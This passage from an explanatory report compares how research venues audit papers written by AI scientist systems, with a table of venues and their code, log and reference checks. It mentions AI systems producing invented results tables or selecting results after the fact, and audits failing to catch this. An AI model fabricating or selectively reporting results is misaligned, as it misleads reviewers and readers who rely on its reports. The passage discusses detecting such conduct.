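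Some journals go further. According to Dong and colleagues, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* has authors state which tables and figures their code reproduces and why the rest can't be reproduced.

| Venue | What it examines | Required? | Could it expose an invented table of results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 position track | The wording of the text and, on appeal, its version history | Yes | No |
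| ICLR main conference | Authors' account of how they used AI; references | Yes | No |
| Agents4Science | Authors' checklists; references; submitted code | Checklists required | Sometimes, through the code audit |
| OSDI and ACM CAIS | Code, data and other artifacts of accepted papers | No | Sometimes, if the authors take part |
| STAI-X | The code behind every table and figure in accepted papers | Yes | Often, if the experiment is short enough to rerun |

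Luo and colleagues recommend that venues require the code and complete logs for any paper by an AI scientist system. None of the venues in the table does this. Even the STAI-X audit would have had trouble detecting post-hoc selection, because its checklist covered only the results that authors chose to report. The version history that NeurIPS demanded for text would be more useful for experiments. It would list every run, including abandoned ones, and AI scientist systems can produce it automatically.

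Bans on AI-written papers could make these records harder to get. An author who submits the full logs of an AI scientist system also reveals that the system wrote the paper. If that leads to rejection, authors willing to break the ban will submit the PDF without the logs.
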